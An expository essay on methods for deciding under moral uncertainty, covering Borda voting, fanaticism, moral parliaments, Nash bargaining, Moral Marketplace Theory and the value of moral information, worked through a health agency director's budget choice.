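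Many voting theorists prefer methods that always elect a candidate who would beat every other one head to head. These would also pick B for the agency, since it beats A by 0.60 to 0.40 and C by 0.65 to 0.35. MacAskill and colleagues reject these methods because gaining credence in a theory can make the result worse by that theory's ranking. In their example, a military commander named Jane is choosing among four plans and has credence in five moral theories, and one such method picks plan D. She then hears good arguments for a theory that ranks D above B, but when her credence in it rises from 1/16 to 1/4, the method switches to B. The Borda rule never has this problem. Its reputation for encouraging voters to lie about their preferences doesn't matter here, because a moral theory cannot misreport its ranking.

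Its main weakness is that its result depends on which options are listed. Suppose the agency could also open the promised clinic a year late (D). All three theories rank D below opening it on time. T1 and T3 also rank D below B, but T2 ranks it above B, because a late clinic keeps more of the promise than a mixed programme does. With D on the list, C gets 1.95 points and B gets 1.90, so adding an option that nobody should choose changes the director's choice from B to C.

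MacAskill and colleagues offer a partial remedy for cases where one option is split into several, such as flicking a trolley switch to the left or to the right. Each option gets a size, and its score from a theory is the total size of the options ranked below it minus that of the options ranked above it. B wins again, by about 0.17 to 0.13, if the punctual and late clinics count as two halves of one option, but C still wins if they count as separate options of the same size as the others. Tarsney doubts that there is a principled way to assign these sizes.

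The rule also treats every step in a ranking as equally large, a natural assumption that a theory that only ranks options does not support. If the theory does have meaningful gaps between options, the rule ignores their sizes. T2's scores for A, B and C could be 0, 7 and 10 or 0, 1 and 10, and the rule would assign the same points.

### Theories that differ in structure

The director may have to combine T1, which scores options, with a version of T2 that only ranks them. Tarsney argues that theories vary much more than this. A strict libertarian theory might only sort acts into permitted and forbidden. Some theories involve infinite values, or two kinds of value, the second of which only breaks ties in the first. Common-sense morality may compare numbers of lives precisely, beauty only roughly, and the punishment of innocent people in some other way.

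Tarsney considers three approaches. The first, structural enrichment, adds the missing information, for example by turning rankings into Borda points and then normalizing them alongside real scores. MacAskill and colleagues very tentatively recommend this. Tarsney objects that it involves making things up, and he doesn't see how to extend it to infinite values or theories with several dimensions.

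Structural depletion does the reverse, using only the information that all theories provide. In Tarsney's example, Alice has credence 0.49 in a theory that favours one option by 100 points, 0.49 in a comparable theory that favours the other by 1 point, and 0.02 in a theory that only ranks the second option higher. Without the scores, she picks the second option because her credence in the theories that favour it totals 0.51. It seems absurd to ignore a difference of 100 to 1 because of a 2% credence in a theory without scores.

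Tarsney tentatively defends a third approach, multi-stage aggregation, as the least bad. It first combines the theories that have comparable scores, then treats the result as a single theory with their total credence and combines it with the rest using a simpler rule. He illustrates it with the case of Betty, who can save five people from a runaway truck by destroying it, but this would kill its innocent driver and ruin a load of priceless art.

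| Theory | Credence | Destroy the truck | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure and pain matter | 0.30 | −30 | −100 |
| Art matters too | 0.30 | −230 | −100 |
| One may kill innocent threats | 0.25 | Permitted | Forbidden |
| One may not | 0.15 | Forbidden | Permitted |

The first two theories share a scale. Together they give −78 for destroying the truck and −60 for doing nothing, so they count as one theory that favours doing nothing, with credence 0.60. Adding the 0.15 from the last theory gives 0.75 for doing nothing. Adding up credences without first combining the two theories would have favoured destroying the truck by 0.55 to 0.45.

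The weakness is that a narrow lead in the first stage counts as much as a huge one. Suppose T1 and T3 share a scale and T2 only ranks the options. The combined scores from T1 and T3 are 4.0 for A, 3.65 for B and 0.5 for C. In the second stage, A's small lead over B becomes a first-place ranking with credence 0.65, and A wins whether the director counts first places or Borda points. B loses even though its combined score was nearly as high and T2 ranks it above A.

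MacAskill and colleagues rejected such methods because losing confidence in a theory can help the option it ranks first. Suppose someone has credence 4/9 in a theory that only ranks X first, Y second and Z third, 2/9 in a second theory that scores them 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in a third that scores them 0, 10 and 20 on the same scale. Together, the two scored theories rank Z first, and Z wins because their combined credence is 5/9. If the person then rejects the second theory completely, the credences in the other two become 4/7 and 3/7, and X wins, even though the rejected theory ranked X first. Tarsney pointed out to them that their own one-step method has a similar fault when the facts are also uncertain. Their preferred response is to average over facts and moral theories together, which overrides any moral theory's own rule for handling risk.

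### When a tiny credence decides

Now suppose that all the scores do share a scale. The director hears an argument that B and C would each involve a terrible wrong, and gives the theory behind it (T4) a credence of 0.01. T4 scores A at 0 and both B and C at −1,000. The director multiplies the other three credences by 0.99.

- A: 0.99 × 4.0 + 0.01 × 0 = 3.96
- B: 0.99 × 6.1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) ≈ −3.96
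- C: 0.99 × 4.0 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −6.04

A wins. This is fanaticism, because a theory that the director thinks is 99% likely to be false determines the choice. A credence of about 0.0021 in T4 would have been enough with stakes of 1,000, as would a credence of one in a million with stakes of about 2.1 million.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that can either reach an unconscious person in one room or break down the door of a second, where there is a 50% chance that four people are trapped. A utilitarian theory with credence 0.99 slightly favours the second room, at −1 against −2. A duty theory with credence 0.01 strongly favours the first, at −1,000 against −10,000. The credence-weighted averages are −11.98 for the first room and −100.99 for the second, so the robot chooses the first room, against the view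 of nearly everyone it is meant to serve.

They also define fanaticism precisely. A method is fanatical at level k if, for any starting set of theories and options, one can add theories with a total credence of at most k that alone determine the final ranking, even though the original theories would have ranked the options differently. They prove that MEC is fanatical at every level, however small, by making the added theory's smallest gap between options large enough to outweigh everything else.

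Several methods prevent T4 from deciding the agency's case.

| Method | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEC | 3.96 | −3.96 | −6.04 | A |
| MEC with no score below −100 | 3.96 | 5.04 | 2.96 | B |
| Variance normalization | −0.29 | 0.49 | −0.20 | B |
| Ignoring credences below 0.05 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 4.0 | B |
| Trimmed mean, 10% at each end | 3.96 | 6.04 | 3.96 | B |
| Highest median | 0 | 6 | 2 | B |

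Bounds are the simplest option, but the director picks B with a limit of −200 and A with a limit of −210, so someone has to justify the exact number. A bound also implies that, beyond some point, killing more people makes no difference.

Normalization works because it ignores the size of T4's stakes. T4 would have the same influence if it scored B and C at −1 instead of −1,000. *Statistical normalization methods* suggests that people might choose to normalize even when they know how the theories compare. In its example, someone has a credence of 0.0001% in the view that lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. On the natural comparison, this person could almost never lie, even to save billions of people. But normalization would also ignore the size of the stakes in a genuine moral emergency.

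A familiar problem with ignoring credences below a cutoff is that a theory can drop out when someone divides it into two versions. The cutoff can also exclude the truth. Someone raised in a slave-owning society might have had a credence of only 0.04 in the view that slavery was a grave wrong. With a cutoff of 0.05, they would have ignored that view completely.

The last two methods in the table come from Szabo and colleagues. The trimmed mean sets aside the most extreme evaluations of each option, up to a fixed share of credence at either end, and averages the rest. With a share of 10%, theories with a total credence of up to 0.1 can't dominate the result, though theories with slightly more still can. The highest median picks the option whose middle evaluation, weighted by credence, is best. It is never fanatical, but any theory with a credence above 0.5 determines the choice, however much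 is at stake according to the others. Szabo and colleagues consider this a serious drawback and suggest moderate trimming as a compromise.

Another drawback of the median is that it requires more comparison between theories than MEC does. Adding 10 to every T3 score does not change T3's ranking, the gaps between its options, or MEC's answer. But it changes the medians to 10 for A, 7 for B and 10 for C, so B drops from first place to last. To use the median, the director must know whether a score of zero means the same thing on every theory.

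One could also accept the result. If there were a 1% chance that the drugs for B and C were contaminated and would kill a thousand people, nobody would call the director a fanatic for choosing A. Someone who thinks that moral and factual risks deserve the same treatment, and that the −1,000 is on the same scale as the other scores, has good reason to be equally careful here.

There may be many unlikely theories with enormous stakes, and they don't all favour the same option. Suppose a fifth theory scores A at −1,000 and both B and C at 0, and the director shrinks the first three credences to make room for it. The director should then choose A if the credence in this theory is 0.007, but B if it is 0.008. Nobody can estimate such credences that precisely, so accepting the result often leaves the director without a usable answer. It is more useful to ask where the −1,000 came from. If the director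 can support it with a comparison like those between the two utilitarians, on a point where T4 and the other theories agree, the director should take it seriously. If it is only someone's way of writing "very wrong", the director has no reason to let it outweigh the other three theories.

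## Letting theories bargain in a moral parliament

People can make a deal without measuring their gains on a common scale. A farmer who swaps eggs for a neighbour's firewood doesn't need to know whether the neighbour enjoys the eggs more than the farmer enjoys the fire. Some philosophers therefore suggest that a person who can't compare how much is at stake according to different moral theories should imagine supporters of those theories negotiating.

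In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that a person unsure which moral theory is right imagine a parliament. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. In Bostrom's example, someone with credence 0.9 in egoism and 0.1 in total utilitarianism would mostly live selfishly but might give some income to research on threats to human survival, because the utilitarian delegates would give up their influence on other matters to secure that donation.

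Bostrom had worked on the idea with Toby Ord and called it a kind of metaphor. Ten years later, richard_ngo (2019), in *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, reported finding no paper that worked it out in detail. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, then supplied much of that detail.

### Voting by chance

The delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, a rule Newberry and Ord call proportional chances voting. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins.

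Suppose the health agency's director sets up a parliament of 100, with 40 delegates for the total-benefit theory (T1), 35 for the duty theory (T2) and 25 for the worst-off-first theory (T3). If every delegate votes for their favourite option, treating the most people (A) has a 40% chance of winning, the promised clinic (C) 35% and the mixed programme (B) 25%. T1's delegates then expect a score of 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 6 = 5.5.

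| How the delegates vote | Expected score on T1 | On T2 | On T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for their own favourite | 5.5 | 5.25 | 1.95 |
| All for B | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Every delegate does better if they all vote for B, so they have good reason to agree on it.

But the agreement has to be binding. If T1's delegates went back to A while everyone else voted for B, their expected score would rise from 6 to 7.6. T2's delegates could similarly raise theirs from 7 to 8.05 by going back to C. If both groups did this, their expected scores would fall back to 5.5 and 5.25. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking a deal but both lose if both break it. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* calls the model "under-specified" and lists such dilemmas among the details to work out. Newberry and Ord let delegates make deals before the vote, and the simplest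 solution is to add a rule that nobody can break them.

Chance voting matters most when one theory has a majority. Suppose the director's credence in T1 were 0.60, with T2 and T3 sharing the rest in the same proportion as before. Under ordinary voting, T1's delegates could pass A alone and would have no reason to bargain. Under chance voting, they believe A has only a 60% chance of being chosen, which gives them an expected score of 7.0. If all the delegates agreed to give 30% of the votes to A and 70% to B, T1's expected score would rise to 7.2, T2's from 3.5 to 4.9, and T3's from 1.3 to 3.5. The smaller parties can therefore offer T1's delegates a lower risk of getting C in exchange for votes for B, which then wins the count with 70%.

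T1's delegates have been misled, since they agreed to an expected score of 7.2 and got 6, when their majority could have given them 10. Newberry and Ord accept the deception because it keeps the incentive to compromise without the risk that a real lottery would pick an option almost every delegate rejects. The deception wrongs nobody, as the delegates are imaginary, but it changes the result, so its defenders need to explain why a theory with credence 0.60 should have less power than its delegates could have used.

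### How well the parliament finds compromises

Newberry and Ord argue that compromise is often the appropriate choice, and that maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) tends to miss it. Suppose someone has credence 0.7 in theory X and 0.3 in theory Y. X's favourite option scores 1 on X and 0 on Y, Y's favourite scores the reverse, and a compromise scores 0.55 on both. If the scores are comparable, this person should choose X's favourite under MEC, because it has the highest expected score, 0.70. In the parliament, X's delegates expect 0.70 and Y's expect 0.30 if they all vote for their favourites. If they agree to give 60% of the votes to the compromise and 40% to X's favourite, they expect 0.73 and 0.33, and the compromise wins the vote.

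Newberry and Ord also think that some versions of the parliament could choose compromises that MEC would never recommend, such as an option that scores 0.45 on both theories. This seems unlikely under chance voting, because the delegates could expect 0.50 each by splitting their votes equally between the two favourites, and would have no reason to settle for 0.45.

Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is ordering dinner. She would enjoy the pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. Her parliament has 40 delegates who think only human welfare matters, 30 who also count pigs but not clams, 10 who count all animals, and 20 who think eating pork is always wrong. My Favourite Theory selects the pie. The most-likely-right rule selects the linguine, which half the delegates consider permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, because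 nobody strongly objects to it.

Bargaining may not lead there. The linguine is the first choice of the 30 delegates who count pigs but not clams, the second choice of the 40 who count only humans, and acceptable to the 20 who object only to pork. Only 10 strongly oppose it, and in a vote about a single meal they have little to offer the others in exchange for giving it up. They would have more to offer if the parliament were also deciding other questions.

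### A formula for the bargain

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the imagined talks with a formula. It comes from the mathematician John Nash, who worked out what reasonable bargainers would agree on. Each theory's gain from an option is the option's score minus the score the theory would get if the talks failed. The chosen option is the one with the highest Nash product:

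Nash product = (gain on T1)^(credence in T1) × (gain on T2)^(credence in T2) × (gain on T3)^(credence in T3)

The director doesn't need to put the theories on a common scale to use this method. Multiplying all of T1's scores by 50 would multiply every option's product by the same factor, so the ranking would not change. Splitting T1 into two identical theories with credence 0.20 each would not change it either, because x^0.20 × x^0.20 = x^0.40.

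Nash's original formula gave the bargainers equal power, and Kaczmarek and colleagues list the four conditions from which he derived it. Changing the units of anyone's scores must not change which option is chosen. No available alternative may be better than the chosen option for one bargainer and at least as good for the rest. Bargainers in identical positions must get identical results. Removing an option that would not have been chosen must not change the choice.

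The director still has to decide what would happen if the talks failed, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. Failed talks between a union and an employer usually have a real outcome, such as a strike, but talks between imaginary delegates don't. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possibilities: each theory might get its worst available result, each theory's favourite option might win with a chance equal to the credence in that theory, or there might be a fixed default, such as doing nothing.

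The agency's result depends heavily on this choice. In the table below, the delegates may also agree on a lottery between programmes.

| What happens if the talks fail | Scores on T1, T2 and T3 | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Each theory gets its worst result from A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| The agency spends nothing | −5, −5, −5 | B |
| Each favourite wins with a chance equal to the credence behind it | 5.5, 5.25, 1.95 | B with a chance of about 95%, otherwise A |
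| The agency funds the clinic | 0, 10, 2 | C |

If the disagreement point is zero, the weighted product of gains is zero for both A and C, because each gives at least one theory no gain. B's product is 6^0.40 × 7^0.35 × 5^0.25, or about 6.05. If failed talks instead lead to a lottery over the theories' favourite options, T1 gains only 0.5 from B over the lottery, so its delegates can hold out for a small chance of A.

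If the clinic is the default, T2's delegates already have the best result they could get and will refuse every offer, so the clinic wins even if credence in T2 is very low. If the default were A, T1's delegates would refuse in the same way. Someone could argue that the clinic is the natural default because the agency promised to fund it, but only T2 gives promises that much importance, so a supporter of T1 could reply that the argument assumes T2's view of promises.

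Bad choices of default can also bring back fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the Nash formula somewhat more resistant to it than MEC, but not immune.

### Trades between issues

Delegates have more to trade when they decide several questions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She splits her credence equally between a total utilitarian theory and common-sense morality. The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours giving to reduce extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. Each cell below gives the utilitarian score first, then the common-sense score.

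| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the delegates bargain over both questions together, the utilitarians give way on the killing in return for getting their way on the money. Jenny lets two people die and gives to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories. But if they bargain over each question separately, they have nothing to trade. Under the Nash formula, Jenny then tosses a fair coin for each question, and her expected total score is 0 on both theories.

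Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. The problem is serious because nobody can bargain over a whole lifetime of choices at once, and picking any smaller set seems arbitrary. MEC doesn't have this problem when the questions are independent. On these scores, killing the one is better by 1 on the utilitarian theory and worse by 19 on common-sense morality, so under MEC Jenny should let the two die whether or not she is also thinking about the money.

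Newberry and Ord acknowledge the same dilemma. If the parliament takes questions one at a time, it can make a series of choices that is worse according to every theory than another series, and its preferences can be cyclic (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). Settling everything at once avoids these problems but gives hardly any practical guidance. They recommend using common sense to decide when to convene the parliament, for instance when the stakes are significant and the options are fairly well defined.

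Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a more definite rule, called decisionism, under which the delegates should bargain over all the plans the person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both of her questions together, so she should. The rule doesn't require a complete plan for the rest of a person's life, because nobody except perhaps a dying person can settle on one.

This works for Jenny because she knows about both questions. If she learned about the money a year after letting the two people die, the utilitarian delegates would have lost that vote, or the coin toss, and received nothing in return. The parliament would need a record of past concessions. Harry Lloyd extends a related theory to contracts about future choices and to credences that change over time in a 2022 working paper, but a person would then have to keep track of unreturned concessions between theories they may no longer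 believe.

### Dividing the money

Lloyd's property rights theory allocates resources instead of votes. Each moral theory controls a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it. If someone has credence 0.6 in a theory that favours global health and 0.4 in one that favours future generations, they should by default give 60% of their donations to the first cause and 40% to the second. Plant (2022) developed a similar proposal in *Wheeling and dealing*, and Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant then worked together on what they call Moral Marketplace Theory.

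They argue that many people find proportional giving intuitive, and that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. MEC rarely supports it. Suppose Jane has credence 0.6 in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming pills does five times as much good as a dollar given to a soup kitchen, and 0.4 in a theory on which the reverse is true. If the two theories share a scale, and she gives d% of her money to deworming, the credence-weighted average score is 260 + 0.8d. This is highest when d is 100, so under MEC she should give the soup kitchen nothing.

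The Nash formula can also support a 60–40 split if the disagreement point is the worst result for each theory. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that it treats the split as no better than a lottery with a 60% chance of giving all the money to deworming and a 40% chance of giving it all to soup kitchens, because both have the same expected score on each theory. People who want to divide their donations usually wouldn't be as happy to gamble the whole sum, so the formula doesn't capture their reason for dividing it.

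Simple division can also waste money. Suppose Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. Half of her money would go to a fertility programme and half to contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Kaczmarek and colleagues assign a score of 0 on both theories to this split, and a score of 3 on both to spending everything on malaria nets. The representatives would therefore sign a contract to buy nets.

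In Moral Marketplace Theory, the disagreement point is what happens if each representative spends their own share as their theory recommends. The representatives sign a contract only if it improves on that outcome, and the Nash formula determines which contract they sign. This gives a reason for choosing that disagreement point, but the reason depends on accepting that theories should own shares.

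The agency could apply this to its budget. If scores rise in proportion to spending, dividing the money gives 5.5 on T1, 5.25 on T2 and 1.95 on T3, the same scores as the lottery over favourites, so the representatives would all prefer to pool the money for B. But 35% of the money might not be enough to open a clinic. T2's score would then be only 1.75, all of it from T3's spending on B, and its representative would bargain from a weaker position just because it is hard to build part of a clinic.

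Moral Marketplace Theory is less demanding than MEC. Suppose George has saved a few thousand dollars for a car and has credence 0.1 in Peter Singer's view that he must give the money to save a child. Common-sense morality permits him to give it or keep it. Under Moral Marketplace Theory, he must give at least 10% and may spend the rest on the car. Under MEC, on MacAskill and colleagues' rough estimate, the same credence is enough to make it appropriate to give the full cost of saving a child.

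### Choices that nobody can divide

Many moral choices involve nothing that could be divided among theories. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each theory's representative a lottery ticket, with a chance of deciding the matter equal to the person's credence in that theory. The representatives can make contracts before the draw.

They illustrate this with flooded mine shafts. Ten giraffes are trapped in shaft A and twenty canaries in shaft B, and a rescuer only has time to block one shaft. The rescuer finds two theories equally plausible. One counts a canary's life as much as a giraffe's, and the other counts it a quarter as much.

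| Action | Equal status | Canaries count a quarter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A, saving 10 giraffes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B, saving 20 canaries | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Block neither, saving 6 giraffes and 12 canaries | 16 | 8 | 12 |

If each representative planned to save their favourite animals, the lottery would have an expected score of 15 on the equal-status theory and 7.5 on the other. Blocking neither shaft scores 16 and 8, so in the marketplace both representatives would sign a contract to do that. MEC instead favours saving the canaries, which has a slightly higher average score. The scores can be averaged because both theories give a giraffe's life a value of 1, which puts them on the same scale.

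No contract is possible when the theories are directly opposed. Suppose someone has credence 0.1 in a theory that requires pushing George in front of a trolley to save two strangers, and 0.9 in a theory that forbids it. The lottery would then give a 10% chance that the person has to push him. One of the three co-authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They also offer a version in which, once the contracts are signed, the person takes the option most likely to win the lottery, so George would not be pushed. This is close to Bostrom's trick of letting the delegates expect a lottery but then choosing the option with the most votes.

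### Trying the rules on a computer

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built an online moral parliament for people deciding how to give money away. Users seat delegates for different worldviews, which combine moral theories with attitudes such as willingness to take risks. Each worldview assigns weights between 0 and 1 to different kinds of beneficiary, to present and future people, to preventing harm and creating benefits, and to different sorts of value. Users then choose among 19 hypothetical projects and pick a rule for combining the worldviews' scores.

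A project's score depends on the size of its effects and on how much of them a worldview values. In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues provide numbers for a healthcare version. They assume that vaccine research brings 10% of its benefits to present people and the rest to future people. Antiviral drugs bring all their benefits to present people, because they treat those who are ill now. The "rule of rescue" worldview gives present people a weight of 1 and future people a weight of 0, so on this dimension it values a tenth of the research's benefits and all of the drugs' benefits. The "social engineer" worldview gives present people 0.25 and future people 1, so it values 0.925 of the research's benefits and 0.25 of the drugs' benefits.

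In one test, Rethink Priorities modelled the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good. Two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds, roughly matching a 2019 survey. The parliament considered nine projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. Clatterbuck and colleagues separately gave six worldviews equal representation and asked how a local government should spend a COVID-19 grant on five projects.

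| Rule | Effective altruists' parliament | COVID-19 grant |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Strongly favours preventing catastrophes | No result, because all six worldviews tie |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and a project on AI risk | Everything to vaccine research |
| Approval voting | Several projects across cause areas | Research on a new vaccine and outreach for existing ones |
| Moral marketplace | The widest spread, along with Nash bargaining | Several projects, but nothing for enforcing mask rules |

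Ranked-choice voting gave all the effective altruists' money to shrimp welfare, and the Borda rule gave the whole COVID-19 grant to vaccine outreach. A rule that makes the least satisfied worldview as satisfied as possible split that grant almost evenly.

Some of these differences follow directly from the rules, since the Borda rule and ranked-choice voting can select only one project, while the marketplace divides the money unless the worldviews agree on a favourite. The difference between MEC and the Borda rule on the COVID-19 grant is more informative, as each chose a different single project. MEC chose research because two worldviews valued it so highly that it had the best average, while the Borda rule chose outreach because every worldview ranked it at least fairly high.

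The results also depend on factual assumptions. One of the projects, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of threats to human survival. In a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, it did poorly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When Rethink Priorities assumed that its effects would be ten times as large, it did well under MEC and Nash bargaining, but still not under approval voting.

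The projects are invented, so these results can't show which charity deserves a donation. Rethink Priorities invites users to enter their own projects and estimates. Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that adding up weighted scores misrepresents absolute prohibitions, as it does under MEC. Researchers at Rethink Priorities found it hard to agree on numbers for the worldviews and projects even when little was at stake. Davis (2025), the organisation's chief executive, argues that the evidence for any method of handling moral uncertainty is weak, and that people should therefore be less confident about which cause is best.

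### Threats and duplicate theories

Delegates who can bargain may also be able to blackmail each other. Suppose the agency has a fourth option, a contract that would keep the promise to the clinic but drain the agency's budget for decades. It scores 9 on T2 and −50 on T1. T2's delegates prefer C, an ordinary clinic, which scores 10 on T2, but they can threaten to vote for the contract unless T1's delegates support C. Under chance voting, the expected score on T1 would fall from 5.5 to −12 if T2's delegates carried out the threat, but only to 1.5 if T1's delegates gave in. C would then have 75% of the votes and win, even though everyone would have preferred B to the original vote on favourites.

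Newberry and Ord say that one could simply stipulate that the delegates don't misrepresent their preferences, and one could ban threats in the same way. But the ban would need a definition of a threat. T2's delegates may refuse to support B unless they get something in return, and it isn't obvious when that becomes blackmail. The rule is clearer in the marketplace, where the disagreement point is fixed as each representative spending their share on what their theory recommends. A representative therefore can't improve their bargaining position by threatening to spend their share on something worse.

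How theories are counted matters less in a parliament than under My Favourite Theory. Newberry and Ord point out that it doesn't matter whether 90 delegates represent one version of utilitarianism or ten versions with nine delegates each, as long as all the versions agree about the choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula has the same advantage.

Kaczmarek and colleagues instead use Nash's original formula, without credences as exponents, and call the difference unimportant for their purposes. But without the exponents, listing the same theory twice can change which option wins. In one of their examples, an option that gives two theories gains of 4 each beats an option that gives them gains of 2 and 6, because 4 × 4 = 16 and 2 × 6 = 12. If the second theory is listed as two identical copies, the products become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and 2 × 6 × 6 = 72, so the second option wins. They could avoid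 this by using credences as exponents.

### Reasons to let theories bargain at all

Supporters of MEC can appeal to its similarity to expected utility theory, but the moral parliament has no equally accepted theory of parliaments to draw on. Real parliaments differ in almost every respect, and Newberry and Ord admit that fully specifying the moral parliament might be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. They also show that the other methods can be described as parliaments. My Favourite Theory gives the largest party absolute power, the most-likely-right rule is a form of approval voting without deals, and under MEC each delegate scores every option and the highest total wins. These descriptions make the methods easier to compare, but they also mean that calling a method a parliament is no reason to prefer it.

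Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that expected utility theory is designed to find good gambles, whereas someone torn between moral theories may be looking for a good compromise. MacAskill himself once described the task as finding the best compromise. But people usually compromise with each other because each person has interests and a claim to be heard, and a false moral theory has neither. If T2 is false, the director doesn't owe its imaginary delegates 35% of the budget. The reason to take T2 seriously is that it may be true. That supports giving T2 more weight as it becomes more probable, but it doesn't obviously support property rights or a particular bargaining formula.

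Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in their 2019 draft that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC, mainly because of small worlds and the way the Nash formula treats lotteries. They reached a milder verdict in the published version, quoted by Kaczmarek and colleagues, that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

Even if MEC is the correct standard, Newberry and Ord think that people might come closer to it by imagining a parliament than by attempting the calculation. The director could ask what a supporter of T2 would say against A, and what they would accept in exchange for the clinic. The answers might well lead the director to B without any scores. Imagining a parliament helps less in a close case, where the director would have to decide what happens if the talks fail and which other decisions are open to negotiation, and would again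 need fairly exact numbers.

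## Deciding whether to argue further or to act

The health agency's director could fund the mixed programme this week, or wait and try to find out whether the total-benefit theory (T1), the duty theory (T2) or the worst-off-first theory (T3) is true. With more argument, the director might rule out another theory or learn which method for weighing the theories is best. Either would take time, and patients are waiting for the money.

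### What one more refutation would change

Suppose the director finds a conclusive argument against one theory and divides that theory's credence between the other two in proportion. The table shows the average scores for treating the most people (A), the mixed programme (B) and the promised clinic (C). It also shows the choice under maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), under the Borda rule, which uses only rankings, and under My Favourite Theory.

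| Theory ruled out | A | B | C | MEC | Borda rule | My Favourite Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 6.10 | 4.00 | B | B | A |
| T1 | 0 | 6.17 | 6.67 | C | C | C |
| T2 | 6.15 | 5.62 | 0.77 | A | B | A |
| T3 | 5.33 | 6.47 | 4.67 | B | A | A |

Refuting one theory can change the choice under MEC without showing which theory is true. If T1 is refuted, the director switches to C but still has a credence of about 0.58 in T2 and 0.42 in T3. B was attractive mainly as a compromise between T1 and T2, so it loses that advantage if either is refuted. Refuting T3 does not change the choice under MEC.

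Ruling out a theory can also make the choice of method matter more. MEC and the Borda rule agree while the director takes all three theories seriously, but they disagree once either T2 or T3 is ruled out. Without T3, the two remaining theories rank the programmes in opposite orders. Under the Borda rule, B gets one point whichever theory is true, while A gets two points if T1 is true and none if T2 is. With a credence of 0.53 in T1, A's expected score is about 1.07, so it narrowly beats B. Under MEC, B keeps a clear lead.

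Few arguments in ethics are conclusive, and a strong but inconclusive one might not change the decision. Under MEC, C ranks above B only if the credence in T1 falls below about 0.077, and A ranks above B only if the credence in T2 falls below about 0.071. If the director is 90% sure of the premises of an argument against T1, T1 could keep a credence of up to 0.10, at which B would still rank first.

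### How much an answer is worth

MacAskill and colleagues use "moral information" for anything that should change a person's beliefs about basic moral questions, such as an argument, an experience or an intuition. They measure its value in the way that decision theorists measure the value of factual information:

Value of information = expected score of the best choice after learning it − expected score of the best choice now

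They illustrate the factual case with an ice-cream seller who can rent a beach stall for $10. The seller will take in $50 if it is sunny and nothing if it rains. Sun and rain are equally likely, so renting yields an average profit of $15. With a perfect forecast, the seller would skip the stall on rainy days and average $20, so the forecast is worth up to $5.

The director can expect 6.1 from choosing B now. If the director first learned which theory was true, they would choose A, C or B accordingly and could expect 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 5 = 8.75. The difference, 2.65, is the most that any argument about the three theories could be worth for this decision, and an argument that only partly settled which theory was true would be worth less.

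| What the director learns | Expected score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Which theory is true | 8.75 | 2.65 |
| Whether T1 is true | 8.00 | 1.90 |
| Whether T2 is true | 7.50 | 1.40 |
| Whether T3 is true | 6.10 | 0 |
| Whether T1 is true, from a source that is right 90% of the time | 7.20 | 1.10 |
| The same, from a source that is right 75% of the time | 6.38 | 0.28 |
| The same, from a source that is right 70% of the time | 6.11 | 0.01 |

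Learning whether T3 is true would not help the director decide, because the director would choose B either way. The director may find the question fascinating, but should not delay the budget to answer it. Consulting a source that is right about T1 70% of the time would help very little. If the source supported T1, the director's credence in T1 would rise to about 0.61, where A and B are nearly tied. If it opposed T1, the director would still choose B.

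### Whether to ask for the truth at all

The figure of 8.75 depends on how the director scores the plan of finding out which theory is true and then following it. Before the director knows the answer, this plan is like the lottery over favourite options in the moral parliament, and its credence-weighted average score is only about 4.5. A director who used that score would prefer B and refuse to learn which theory is true, even for free.

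*The Value of Normative Information* (Russell 2021) describes a smaller case of this problem. Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 to her, or bet it on a fair coin toss for a mug worth 96. She is equally torn between standard expected utility theory, on which the bet is worth 48, and a risk-averse theory, on which it is worth 24. An oracle offers to tell her which theory is correct. Asking the oracle scores 40 on the first theory and 22 on the second, an average of 31, while betting at once averages 36. Both theories rank asking below betting, so any method that respects their agreement rules out asking.

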